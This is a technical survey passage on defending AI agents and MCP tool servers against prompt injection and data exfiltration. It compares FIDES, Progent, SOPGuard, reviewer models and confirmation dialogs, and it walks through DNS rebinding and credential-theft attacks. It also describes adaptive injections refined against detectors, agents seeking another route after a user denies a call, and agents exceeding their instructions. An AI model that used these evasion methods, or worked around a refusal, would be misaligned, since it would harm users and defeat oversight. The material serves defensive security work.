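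- A call with consequences may run only if it depends on trusted data alone.
- A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

Both rules stop call 3, the first because the agent decided to send the file after reading an untrusted page, and the second because the attacker isn't permitted to read it. But if the agent simply puts the page into its context, the first rule also stops call 4, because the agent chose to save the note after reading the same page.

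FIDES gets around this by hiding the page from the planning model:

```text
fetch_page("https://news.example/report")  ->  #page
query_llm("Summarise this", #page)         ->  #summary
save_note(text = #summary)
```

The planning model sees only the names `#page` and `#summary`. A quarantined model reads the page and writes the summary. The choice to call `save_note` is therefore still trusted, but the saved text is not. The developer has to relax the first rule for this tool so that the rule accepts untrusted text but still requires a trusted choice.

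The label also has to stay with the note. If the agent opens the note next week and the notes tool labels everything in it as the user's own writing, the agent will treat any injected text that survived in the summary as trusted data. Costa and colleagues' formal model also labels stored data, but in a real product the tool's developer has to preserve the label.

### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

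Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Using GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful injections with no defence and none with the rules switched on.

The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
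| Basic agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent when both have to obey the rules. The unprotected agent averaged about 84% across the four areas, compared with about 50% for FIDES. That gap will matter more to a developer deciding whether to adopt the design.

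Some of the loss occurs because the model has difficulty using the hidden variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models date from 2024, so the loss may be smaller with current models.

The count of zero successful injections also calls for some caution. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer has no list of the fields attackers will use, and a single field wrongly labelled as trusted could let an injection through. The count also leaves out attacks that changed only the wording of a text.

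FIDES can also leak information through the agent's choice of calls. For example, if the agent opens one web page when a medical result is positive and another when it is negative, anyone who can see which page it opened learns the result, even though neither call contains it. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would rule out too many useful actions.

### Progent: permission rules for one task

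Progent checks the name and arguments of each call instead of the history of the data. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read anything else. In simplified form, the rules for the example would be:

```text
allow fetch_page when url == "https://news.example/report"
allow save_note  when folder == "notes"
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so it stops call 2 before the agent opens the private file. It returns an error message with an instruction to continue the user's task, and the agent can then save the summary.

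Rules written at the start may be too narrow. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice, and the agent learns only from the email that it needs to post on Slack. A model can therefore propose new rules as the agent works. But that model may have read injected text, so Progent compares the new rules with the old ones before applying them.

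Let A(*P*) be the set of all calls that the rules *P* allow. New rules *P′* are a narrowing if every call they allow was already allowed:

A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

A change to the rules is a narrowing if every call the new rules permit was already permitted, and an expansion otherwise. Restricting `save_note` to a single note is a narrowing, and adding `send_email` is an expansion. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to compare the old and new rules. It applies narrowings automatically and requires approval for expansions. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

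With GPT-4o and no defence, 39.9% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. Progent cut this to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. These results suggest that Progent reduces task completion much less than FIDES does, although the two papers used different setups.

Monotonic confinement can't explain these low rates, because Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules. When Progent kept those rules unchanged throughout the task, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would rarely have been interrupted.

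On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

A developer can build Progent into an agent or run it as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy is easier to install but cannot check calls to tools built into the agent. In Tenet's attack through fake Sentry errors, the agents ran the attacker's package with their built-in command-line tool, so a Progent proxy would not have checked that call.

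### Asking a second model

The host can also have a second model check whether each proposed call serves the user's request. In the example, the user asked for a summary of a page and the proposed call emails a private file to a stranger, so the second model would probably reject the call. Nobody has to write rules or labels, and the model can apply common sense to cases nobody anticipated.

If the second model reads the web page, injected text can mislead it as it can the first. If it reads only the user's request and the tool call, it is safer but may lack the context that shows why a legitimate call is necessary. Progent uses a similar separation when it updates its rules. One step decides whether an update might be needed without reading the tool's result, and only a later step reads that result.

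AgentDojo's tool filter is a related but simpler design. Before the agent starts, a model picks the tools that the task needs, and the host removes the rest. Costa and colleagues counted 20 successful injections with the filter, against 152 without it. In the example, the filter would probably remove `send_email`. It can't help if the user's task involves sending an email to someone else, because it ignores the arguments and leaves the tool available for any recipient.

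Other models look for injected text instead of judging calls. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five such detectors on hostile and clean pages:

- WebSentinel missed almost none of the hostile pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the type of site.
- BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the hostile pages.
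- DataSentinel missed every hostile page that imitated X or Discord.

None of the five detectors had low rates of both misses and false alarms. Shi and colleagues likewise found three detectors ineffective on AgentDojo, and suggest that such models fail on text unlike their training data.

An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, is harder to stop. Wang and colleagues automated this process against agents: one model wrote variations of the injected text, a second scored the results and explained the failures, and the first then wrote new variations. In one setting the attack's success rate rose from 42% to 84%. An attacker who can query a detector or a judging model, or run a copy of it, can refine text against it in the same way. Misleading two models at once is harder, but a second model built from the same base may share the first one's weaknesses.

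An easier measure is to keep the agent's planning tied to the user's goal. Wu and colleagues tested web agents by removing or changing individual parts, and their results support both this kind of planning and filtering what the agent sees as defenses against hostile pages. Neither guarantees protection, since the model still selects which call to make.

### A same-origin policy for agents

Browsers had a similar problem when pages from different sites first shared one program, and the same-origin policy solved much of it. An agent that works in a browser can bypass that protection by reading a bank statement on one site and typing its contents into a form on another, because the browser treats the agent's typing as the user's.

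In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described attacks of this kind on several unnamed browsers with built-in agents. In Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the proposed remedy is to record the origin of everything that enters the conversation. The agent may then make requests as follows:

| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
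|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | Only to that site |
| Two or more | None |

The last rule is strict because nobody can determine which origin influenced the model's output. Each file counts as a separate origin. Web search results come from many sites, so the agent may search only before it has read anything else.

In the example, opening the private file would bring a second origin into the conversation, and the agent could not then send the file anywhere. But if the user keeps their notes on a website, the rule also blocks the save, since the conversation already contains the article's origin. The agent also could not compare prices at two hotels, because it could not open the second hotel's site after reading the first. These everyday tasks suggest that the approach is not as flexible as Trail of Bits says. The post presents the rules as a starting point for further research and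 gives no measurements.

### Measurements on five browsers

Wang and colleagues provided measurements five months later. In their main tests, an agent first handled private data on one site, then visited a second site where injected text asked for that data. The tests used imitation websites, with ten kinds of private source and five kinds of destination. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote down exactly the data the attacker wanted.

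The table shows how often agents leaked data from an imitation shop, using hand-written injections. Atlas ran on GPT-5.5 and the other four on GPT-5.4:

| Browser | Runs per destination | X | Discord | GitHub | Reddit | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 100 | 90% | 80% | 93% | 90% | 63% |
| SeeAct | 100 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| BrowserOS | 100 | 66% | 57% | 71% | 42% | 100% |
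| Perplexity Comet | 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The closed products, Comet and Atlas, got only three runs per combination because a person had to operate them. Two leaks in three runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, so the result for any one combination is almost uninformative. The totals across all combinations are more useful. Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs (66%), and Comet in roughly 61% to 67%, depending on the model.

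The results also varied with the type of data and the destination. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data from an imitation personnel site to Reddit in 3% of runs. It leaked to Google Forms much more often, perhaps because a form that asks for personal details looks normal.

Agents could also leak data without an attacker. When one site displayed another inside a frame and the user asked for a summary of the whole page, BrowserOS copied data from the framed site into the outer one every time. Wang and colleagues saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained injected text.

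### SOPGuard: asking before data changes sites

Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, attaches an origin label to whatever the agent reads from a web page. If the agent writes something new from several sources, the model identifies which ones it used, and the new text inherits their labels. Before the agent types text into a page with a different origin, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user.

SOPGuard's rule is more permissive than Trail of Bits'. An agent may read ten sites and still write to one of them without prompting the user, if the text it writes came only from that site. SOPGuard depends on the model to correctly identify where the text came from. Answers from GPT-5.4 and o3 overlapped with the correct ones by at least 95.5% on average, even with ten sites, while GPT-5.4-mini did less well.

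In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to 0.00 and made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer. It had no statistically detectable effect on how many tasks the agent completed, though five runs per setting are too few to reveal a small loss. The leak rate does not count transfers that the user approves, so a user who approves every request would still lose the data.

Wang and colleagues also tried to attack SOPGuard with text intended to make the model name the wrong source. Hand-written versions had almost no effect. Automatically refined ones raised the leak rate slightly but needed many more attempts, because the text had to both cause the leak and hide its origin. The defence is strong, but it can still fail because one of its steps relies on a model's judgement.

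Tools outside the browser can bypass BrowserOS's origin labels. BrowserOS applies the labels when it reads web pages and checks them when the agent uses tools for filling in forms or typing. A file opened by a separate MCP server would have no label unless the developer added one. If the browser does not treat opening a page as writing, an attacker might also put the data in a URL for the agent to open, as Trail of Bits did in its attacks.

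DNS rebinding causes a more basic problem for both proposals, because they define an origin by its name, as browsers do. Suppose the agent's browser opens `http://rebind.example:8000` after the attacker has pointed that name at 127.0.0.1. The page comes from the user's own machine, but its label is the attacker's origin. The agent could then copy the data to another page at the same origin, this one served by the attacker, without crossing any boundary that SOPGuard enforces. The Local Network Access draft proposes that browsers check the real address first for many requests, which would help only with the requests it covers.

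The designs treat the two important calls in the example quite differently:

| Design | Emailing the private file | Saving the summary |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Not in the plan | Allowed |
| FIDES | Blocked by the labels | Allowed if notes may contain untrusted text |
| Progent | Blocked when the agent tries to open the file | Allowed |
| Second model | Probably blocked | Probably allowed |
| Trail of Bits' rule | Blocked | Blocked if the notes are on another site |
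| SOPGuard | Asks the user, if the file came from a web page and the email is written on another site | Asks the user if the notes are on another site |

### When the request does not settle the next step

The example is easy because the user's sentence contains everything the agent needs to know. In other tasks, the agent has to decide its next step from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks in this group, but almost 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and do what it says, such as schedule a payment. FIDES is supposed to refuse some of these, so part of its lower score comes from correct refusals.

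FIDES can let a limited answer from the quarantined model reach the planning model. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in their email, the quarantined model can answer "Is there a meeting request?" with only yes or no. An attacker who controls the email can choose the answer but cannot add an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and guests, which the planning model never sees. The attacker can still create a false meeting, but that is much less serious than controlling the agent. Costa and colleagues did not evaluate this restriction because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

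Vague requests are difficult for every design to handle. "Summarise this page" permits very little, but "sort out my inbox" could justify reading, deleting, forwarding and replying. Rules derived from a vague request must either allow nearly everything or interrupt the user repeatedly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous tasks can lead Progent to permit more than necessary.

Attackers can also do harm using only permitted calls. Progent's rule for `save_note` restricts the folder but not the text, so the note could contain a false summary or a link to a hostile site. Shi and colleagues give the example of text that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. If a developer permits an agent to run a project's tests, an attacker who can change the test files controls what that command does.

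Fetching tools have the same weakness, because a call to `https://news.example/report` still matches its rule if that address redirects to 127.0.0.1.

Someone also has to write the rules and labels, or check those that a model writes. FIDES needs labels for every source of data. Progent's model can write the rules for a task, but organisations must still write any rules they want to apply to all tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hand-written rules are prone to error, and that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its restrictions. The approval step addresses the second problem only if somebody reviews the expansions.

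Several of these designs also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The planning model in FIDES and the rule-writing model in Progent read them before the agent fetches anything. But an MCP server supplies its own descriptions, and *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) reviews research in which malicious descriptions steered agents before they called any tools. An attacker who controls a server can thus influence the plan or the rules while the defence still treats everything as trusted.

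### Calls that never pass through the agent

All of these checks take place in the agent, its browser or a proxy beside them. A page that uses DNS rebinding contacts the tool server by a different path:

```text
Agent's call:    user -> host and model -> check -> MCP client -> tool server
Rebound page:    script -> browser -> tool server
```

If the page sends the server a request to open the private file, CaMeL has no plan to compare with the request, FIDES has no labels to check, and Progent has no call to match against its rules. The agent may not be running at all. A Progent proxy doesn't help if the server also accepts connections that bypass it, as an unprotected server on the loopback address does.

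Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host as the "final programmable control point prior to tool invocation". This is true of calls the agent makes, but for calls from a rebound page the final control point is the server. In their survey, they sort defences by the part of the system that has to apply them, and find that existing protection concentrates on tools, with less for the host, the software supply chain and the transport, where rebinding attacks happen.

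AutoJack shows that the gap remains even when the agent opens the hostile page. Opening the page is part of the plan and matches the rules, and the script then attacks without any further tool call for the defence to inspect.

### A signed record for the server to check

The server could do some of the checking itself if each call came with proof of what the user had authorised. The host would write a short record of the permitted calls and sign it with a secret key. Security engineers call a credential of this kind a capability token, because it grants particular actions instead of general access. For the example, the record might contain:

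```json
{
  "server": "notes",
  "tool": "save_note",
  "arguments": { "folder": "notes" },
  "expires": "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z",
  "single_use_id": "7f3c9a"
}
```

The scheme outlined here is untested. The server would check the signature and expiry time, confirm that the call matches the record, and refuse any repeated identifier. It would not need the text of the user's request, which fits MCP's principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. Both the host and the server would have to support the record, since a standard MCP tool call does not include one.

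A rebound page could not produce a valid signature, so the server would refuse its calls. But an ordinary random token already achieves this with much less work. The signed record adds protection in other cases:

| Call | Ordinary token | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| From a rebound page with no credential | Blocked | Blocked |
| From a rebound page with a stolen long-lived token | Accepted | Blocked |
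| From an agent misled into opening a private file | Accepted | Blocked if no record permits it |
| From an agent misled into saving a false summary | Accepted | Accepted |

The results for the signed record depend on who can get a record signed. If the host signs whatever the model proposes after reading the page, injected text can obtain a valid record for the private file, and the signature no longer shows that the user asked for the call. The host therefore has to derive the record from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, as CaMeL does with its plan and Progent with its initial rules. The scheme then has the same difficulty with vague requests and with tasks whose next step comes from an email.

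The part of the host that signs records also needs protection from web pages. If it is another service running without a password on the loopback address, a rebound page can request a signed record from it and send that record to the tool server. AutoGen Studio's fix for AutoJack has a similar dependency if the developer has turned off login.

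## Asking the user to confirm a tool call

Several of the designs above let the user decide on calls that remain doubtful after every automatic check. The host shows a dialog with the proposed call and waits for an answer before its MCP client sends anything to the server. This works with any existing server, but it protects the user only if they read the dialog.

### Where the dialog appears

The Model Context Protocol specification states that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. It also recommends that clients ask before sensitive operations and show the tool's inputs first, so that the user can notice private data about to leave the machine. Each client decides which operations are sensitive and how long an approval lasts. Because these are recommendations, products differ widely. Cline, for example, ran commands without asking by default.

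The host handles the user's approval. A `tools/call` message has no standard field to show that the user agreed, so the server cannot distinguish an approved call from one that nobody saw. A web page that contacts the server directly triggers no confirmation dialog, so denying every request from the agent does not protect the user against such a page.

### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a developer downloads a project and asks an agent to get it running. An attacker wrote the project's instructions, which recommend a setup script. The approval would go as follows:

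1. The model reads the instructions and proposes a call to `run_command` with the argument `python3 setup.py`.
2. The host finds no saved permission that covers the call, so it shows a dialog.
3. The developer reads the dialog and clicks "Allow once".
4. The client sends the call, and the server runs the script with the developer's privileges.

The dialog might look like this:

```text
The agent wants to run a command:

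    python3 setup.py

[Allow once]   [Always allow python3]   [Deny]
```

The text is complete and accurate, but it doesn't show the developer what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the same command as an example of an uninformative prompt, because approving it permits whatever code the file contains. The dialog may also show a long command in full, but few people can work out the effect of a dense line of shell code in a few seconds.

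Some dialogs also shorten the arguments, which can hide the harmful part. When a client offers one-click installation of a local server, the Model Context Protocol guidance requires it to show the exact command "without truncation". The rule for ordinary tool calls is weaker, stating only that clients "should" show the inputs.

A dialog can also mislead if its wording comes from an untrusted source. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) uses simulated users to compare a summary taken from the web page with a description of the real action. One of these users approves any page-derived summary unless it contains an alarming word, such as "delete" or "pay", that the task did not mention. A false but harmless-sounding label deceives this user by design, so the test illustrates the weakness but can't show how often real people would be deceived. The host can avoid the problem by building the dialog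 from the call's actual arguments. It should not rely on a tool's annotations, such as a claim that the tool only reads data, because the server supplies them. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Even a well-informed approval can become out of date. The developer may open `setup.py`, find it harmless and click "Allow once", but another program or an earlier background command could change the file before the approved command runs. A fetching tool has the same kind of gap when it checks one address and connects to another. The host could close the gap by recording a fingerprint of the file and checking it again immediately before running the command.

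Other calls do harm only in combination. An agent might ask to read a settings file, which seems reasonable, and 20 minutes later ask to open a web address that ends in a long string of characters. If the string is an encoded password from the settings file, the second call leaks it. A dialog that shows one call at a time doesn't help the user connect the two.

Clicking "Deny" may not prevent the action either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. The developer who refuses the setup script may next see its steps as ordinary commands and approve them one by one.

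### Permissions that outlast one call

If the developer clicks "Always allow python3", the host no longer asks before running any Python script, including one that injected text later tells the agent to write. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish approving one call from granting permission for a session or longer.

Many users give agents broad permissions in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 49.5% of active users of its coding agent's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without confirmation. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started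 with permission checks turned off.

One remedy is to narrow each saved permission. For MCP, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes ConLeash, which reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments. Permission to run `python3 setup.py` in one folder would then not cover other scripts, but it would still cover a modified `setup.py` in that folder.

Approval of a whole server can also become outdated. Totten (2026) explains in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* that the operator of a remote server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it. The new description enters the model's context, and a client that asked only at installation doesn't ask again. Totten writes for Zuplo, which sells products for managing such connections, but the point follows from how tool lists work. A client can guard against this by saving the approved descriptions and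 asking again when they change.

### How people answer

Anthropic has published most of the available figures. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its August 2026 post. The same post reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work.

If 97% of the calls were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. Users may reject plans more often because they disagree with the approach, without seeing any danger in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a host should not treat it as a sign that the user wants fewer questions.

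To measure carelessness, a study has to show people a dangerous call. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had each of them work with the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The same commands also went to Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode. The published totals give this breakdown:

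| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers denied about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence that repeated prompts wear people down. Requiring a click as well as auto mode's approval would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110.

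The testers probably caught fewer dangerous commands than they would have in their own work, because they had no files or accounts of their own to lose. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But even if developers on real projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

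*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper from outside the company, covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user had turned off confirmation prompts to avoid hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. Some reports fall into both groups. Because the paper covers only reports of problems, it can't show how often prompts work.

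### What automatic review and sandboxes change

Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposals and five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), they found that users often have to choose between repeated prompts and an automated reviewer whose reasons they can't see.

Anthropic made auto mode, which reviews tool calls automatically, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. A second model reviews the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return, so text on a hostile page can't reach the reviewer directly. The reviewer can also connect calls that a user sees separately. For example, if the agent writes a script and later runs it, the reviewer evaluates what the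 script does. After the reviewer blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the host goes back to asking the user.

The review uses a quick filter to flag anything suspicious and a slower second stage to recheck it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage cut the share of calls wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

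Prompt injection needs a separate test, because an attacker chooses the text. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each:

| Agent | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent models | 0.09% of attacks succeeded | None succeeded |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% succeeded | 5.83% succeeded |

In Claude Code, the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test barely measured how much protection the reviewer adds. The Codex result is more informative, since OpenAI's reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The comparison between the two companies is less reliable because the testers had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, Anthropic paid for the tests, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

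Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was also less common under auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm.

A sandbox limits the damage an approved call can do, so fewer calls need the user's confirmation. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but laborious, because developers have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. An agent that relies on local tool servers needs this kind of access. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

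### OX Security and Anthropic on who is responsible

In April 2026 the security company OX Security claimed that MCP has a systemic flaw that could put 200,000 servers at risk. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the researchers began with GPT Researcher, a program that let users set up their own stdio server by typing a command. Any command the program received ran on the host machine, even if it did not start a working MCP server. In that case, the user saw only an error afterwards.

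The researchers traced this behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code, which starts whatever program the application specifies. They say they ran commands on six companies' live services and that their work led to ten CVE entries. Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to urge caution with stdio and make developers responsible for safe use. OX Security answered that "developers are not security engineers" and that the official kits should protect them.

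In its answer, Anthropic assumes that the person who approves the change owns the machine and understands that a line in a settings file will start a program. This is often true of a developer who installs a server on a laptop. Stdio exists to start programs, so a kit that refused to start them would be useless.

According to OX Security, the person typing the command in GPT Researcher may be a stranger using someone else's server. Asking that person for permission protects nobody, since the attacker would be the one granting it. MCP Inspector and AutoGen Studio had a similar flaw on the developer's own machine, where a web page supplied the command and no one was asked to confirm it. OX Security is right that one can't assume a permission dialog exists wherever the kit runs.

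But OX Security's position would require the kit to make a decision for which it often lacks the information. The kit receives a command and cannot determine whether the owner, a stranger or a web page chose it. The application can determine this, and can limit users to a list of approved servers. The kit could still reduce mistakes by refusing unlisted programs unless the developer explicitly permits them. Anthropic's own experiment strengthens the case for this default, because most testers approved a clearly dangerous command when a dialog did appear.

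### When a server asks the user for input

A server may need something from the user during a call, such as a username or a decision. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two ways to ask. In form mode, the client displays a form and passes the answers to the server. In URL mode, the client asks the user for permission to open a web page, where the user interacts with the server directly and the client doesn't see what they type.

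Under the 2026 revision, a server can ask the user for input only in reply to a call. It ends its reply with the request, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the server no longer has to hold a connection open while it waits for the user.

A developer might hope to use such a form to add the confirmation that web pages otherwise avoid. Before deleting a file, for example, the server could ask whether the user is sure. But the server sends this question to whichever program made the call. After DNS rebinding, that is the attacker's script, which can simply repeat the call with the answer filled in:

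```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "sure": true }
    }
  }
}
```

Asking the user to confirm a tool call protects against a DNS rebinding attack only if the question reaches the user outside the attacking web page, for example in a window that the local tool server itself opens on the desktop.

Forms also give attackers a new way to steal passwords. Servers must use URL mode, not form mode, to request passwords, keys or payment details. Clients must show which server is making the request, and must display the full web address and get the user's consent before opening it. These rules keep a server that follows them from exposing secrets by accident. A malicious server can ignore the ban and label its password field as something else, so the user still has to notice that the form is requesting a password.

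*MCP Phantom Task Injection*, by Belt, demonstrates a credential theft through a non-malicious server under the previous revision. The attacker had obtained the victim's session identifier and used it to start a task on the server, which required no login. The server then sent the victim a form asking for credentials. The victim's client, which was simulated, was set to accept automatically, and the attacker collected the answer. The attack used no injected text. Anthropic closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability because the server broke existing rules, and Belt calls that position fair. Under the new revision, an attacker who makes the call also receives the form.

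In URL mode, an attacker can start a request on a shared server and send the resulting link to another user. If that user logs in, the server may attach their account to the attacker's request. The specification therefore requires the server to check that the person who opens the page is the same person who started the request.

Fake requests may be harder to prevent than misdirected ones. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, warns about MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers display interactive panels inside the AI application. An attacker who manages to store a script in a panel's content can show the user a false request for a password. The panel's sandbox keeps the script away from the rest of the application, but the script can still read what the user types into the panel. The three work for Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, and they describe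 the risk without reporting a test.

Injected text could also lead the agent to call a tool that needs a login, which would trigger a genuine request to the user. The user's answer would still go to the genuine server, so the attacker would need another step to obtain it, such as a tool result that repeats the answer and a second call that sends it to the attacker. This attack is still conjecture.

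In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that injected text can get an agent to reveal a state handle, which the attacker then uses as a credential. A state handle is a string that a server returns so that later calls can refer to the same shopping basket or workflow. This is the analysis of one practitioner, who builds agent systems.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and a server that authenticates its callers can reject a stolen handle. But the specification acknowledges that a handle necessarily works as a credential on a server without authentication, and it recommends making the handle hard to guess and limiting its lifetime. An attacker with a stolen handle would still need to reach such a server, which DNS rebinding could make possible.
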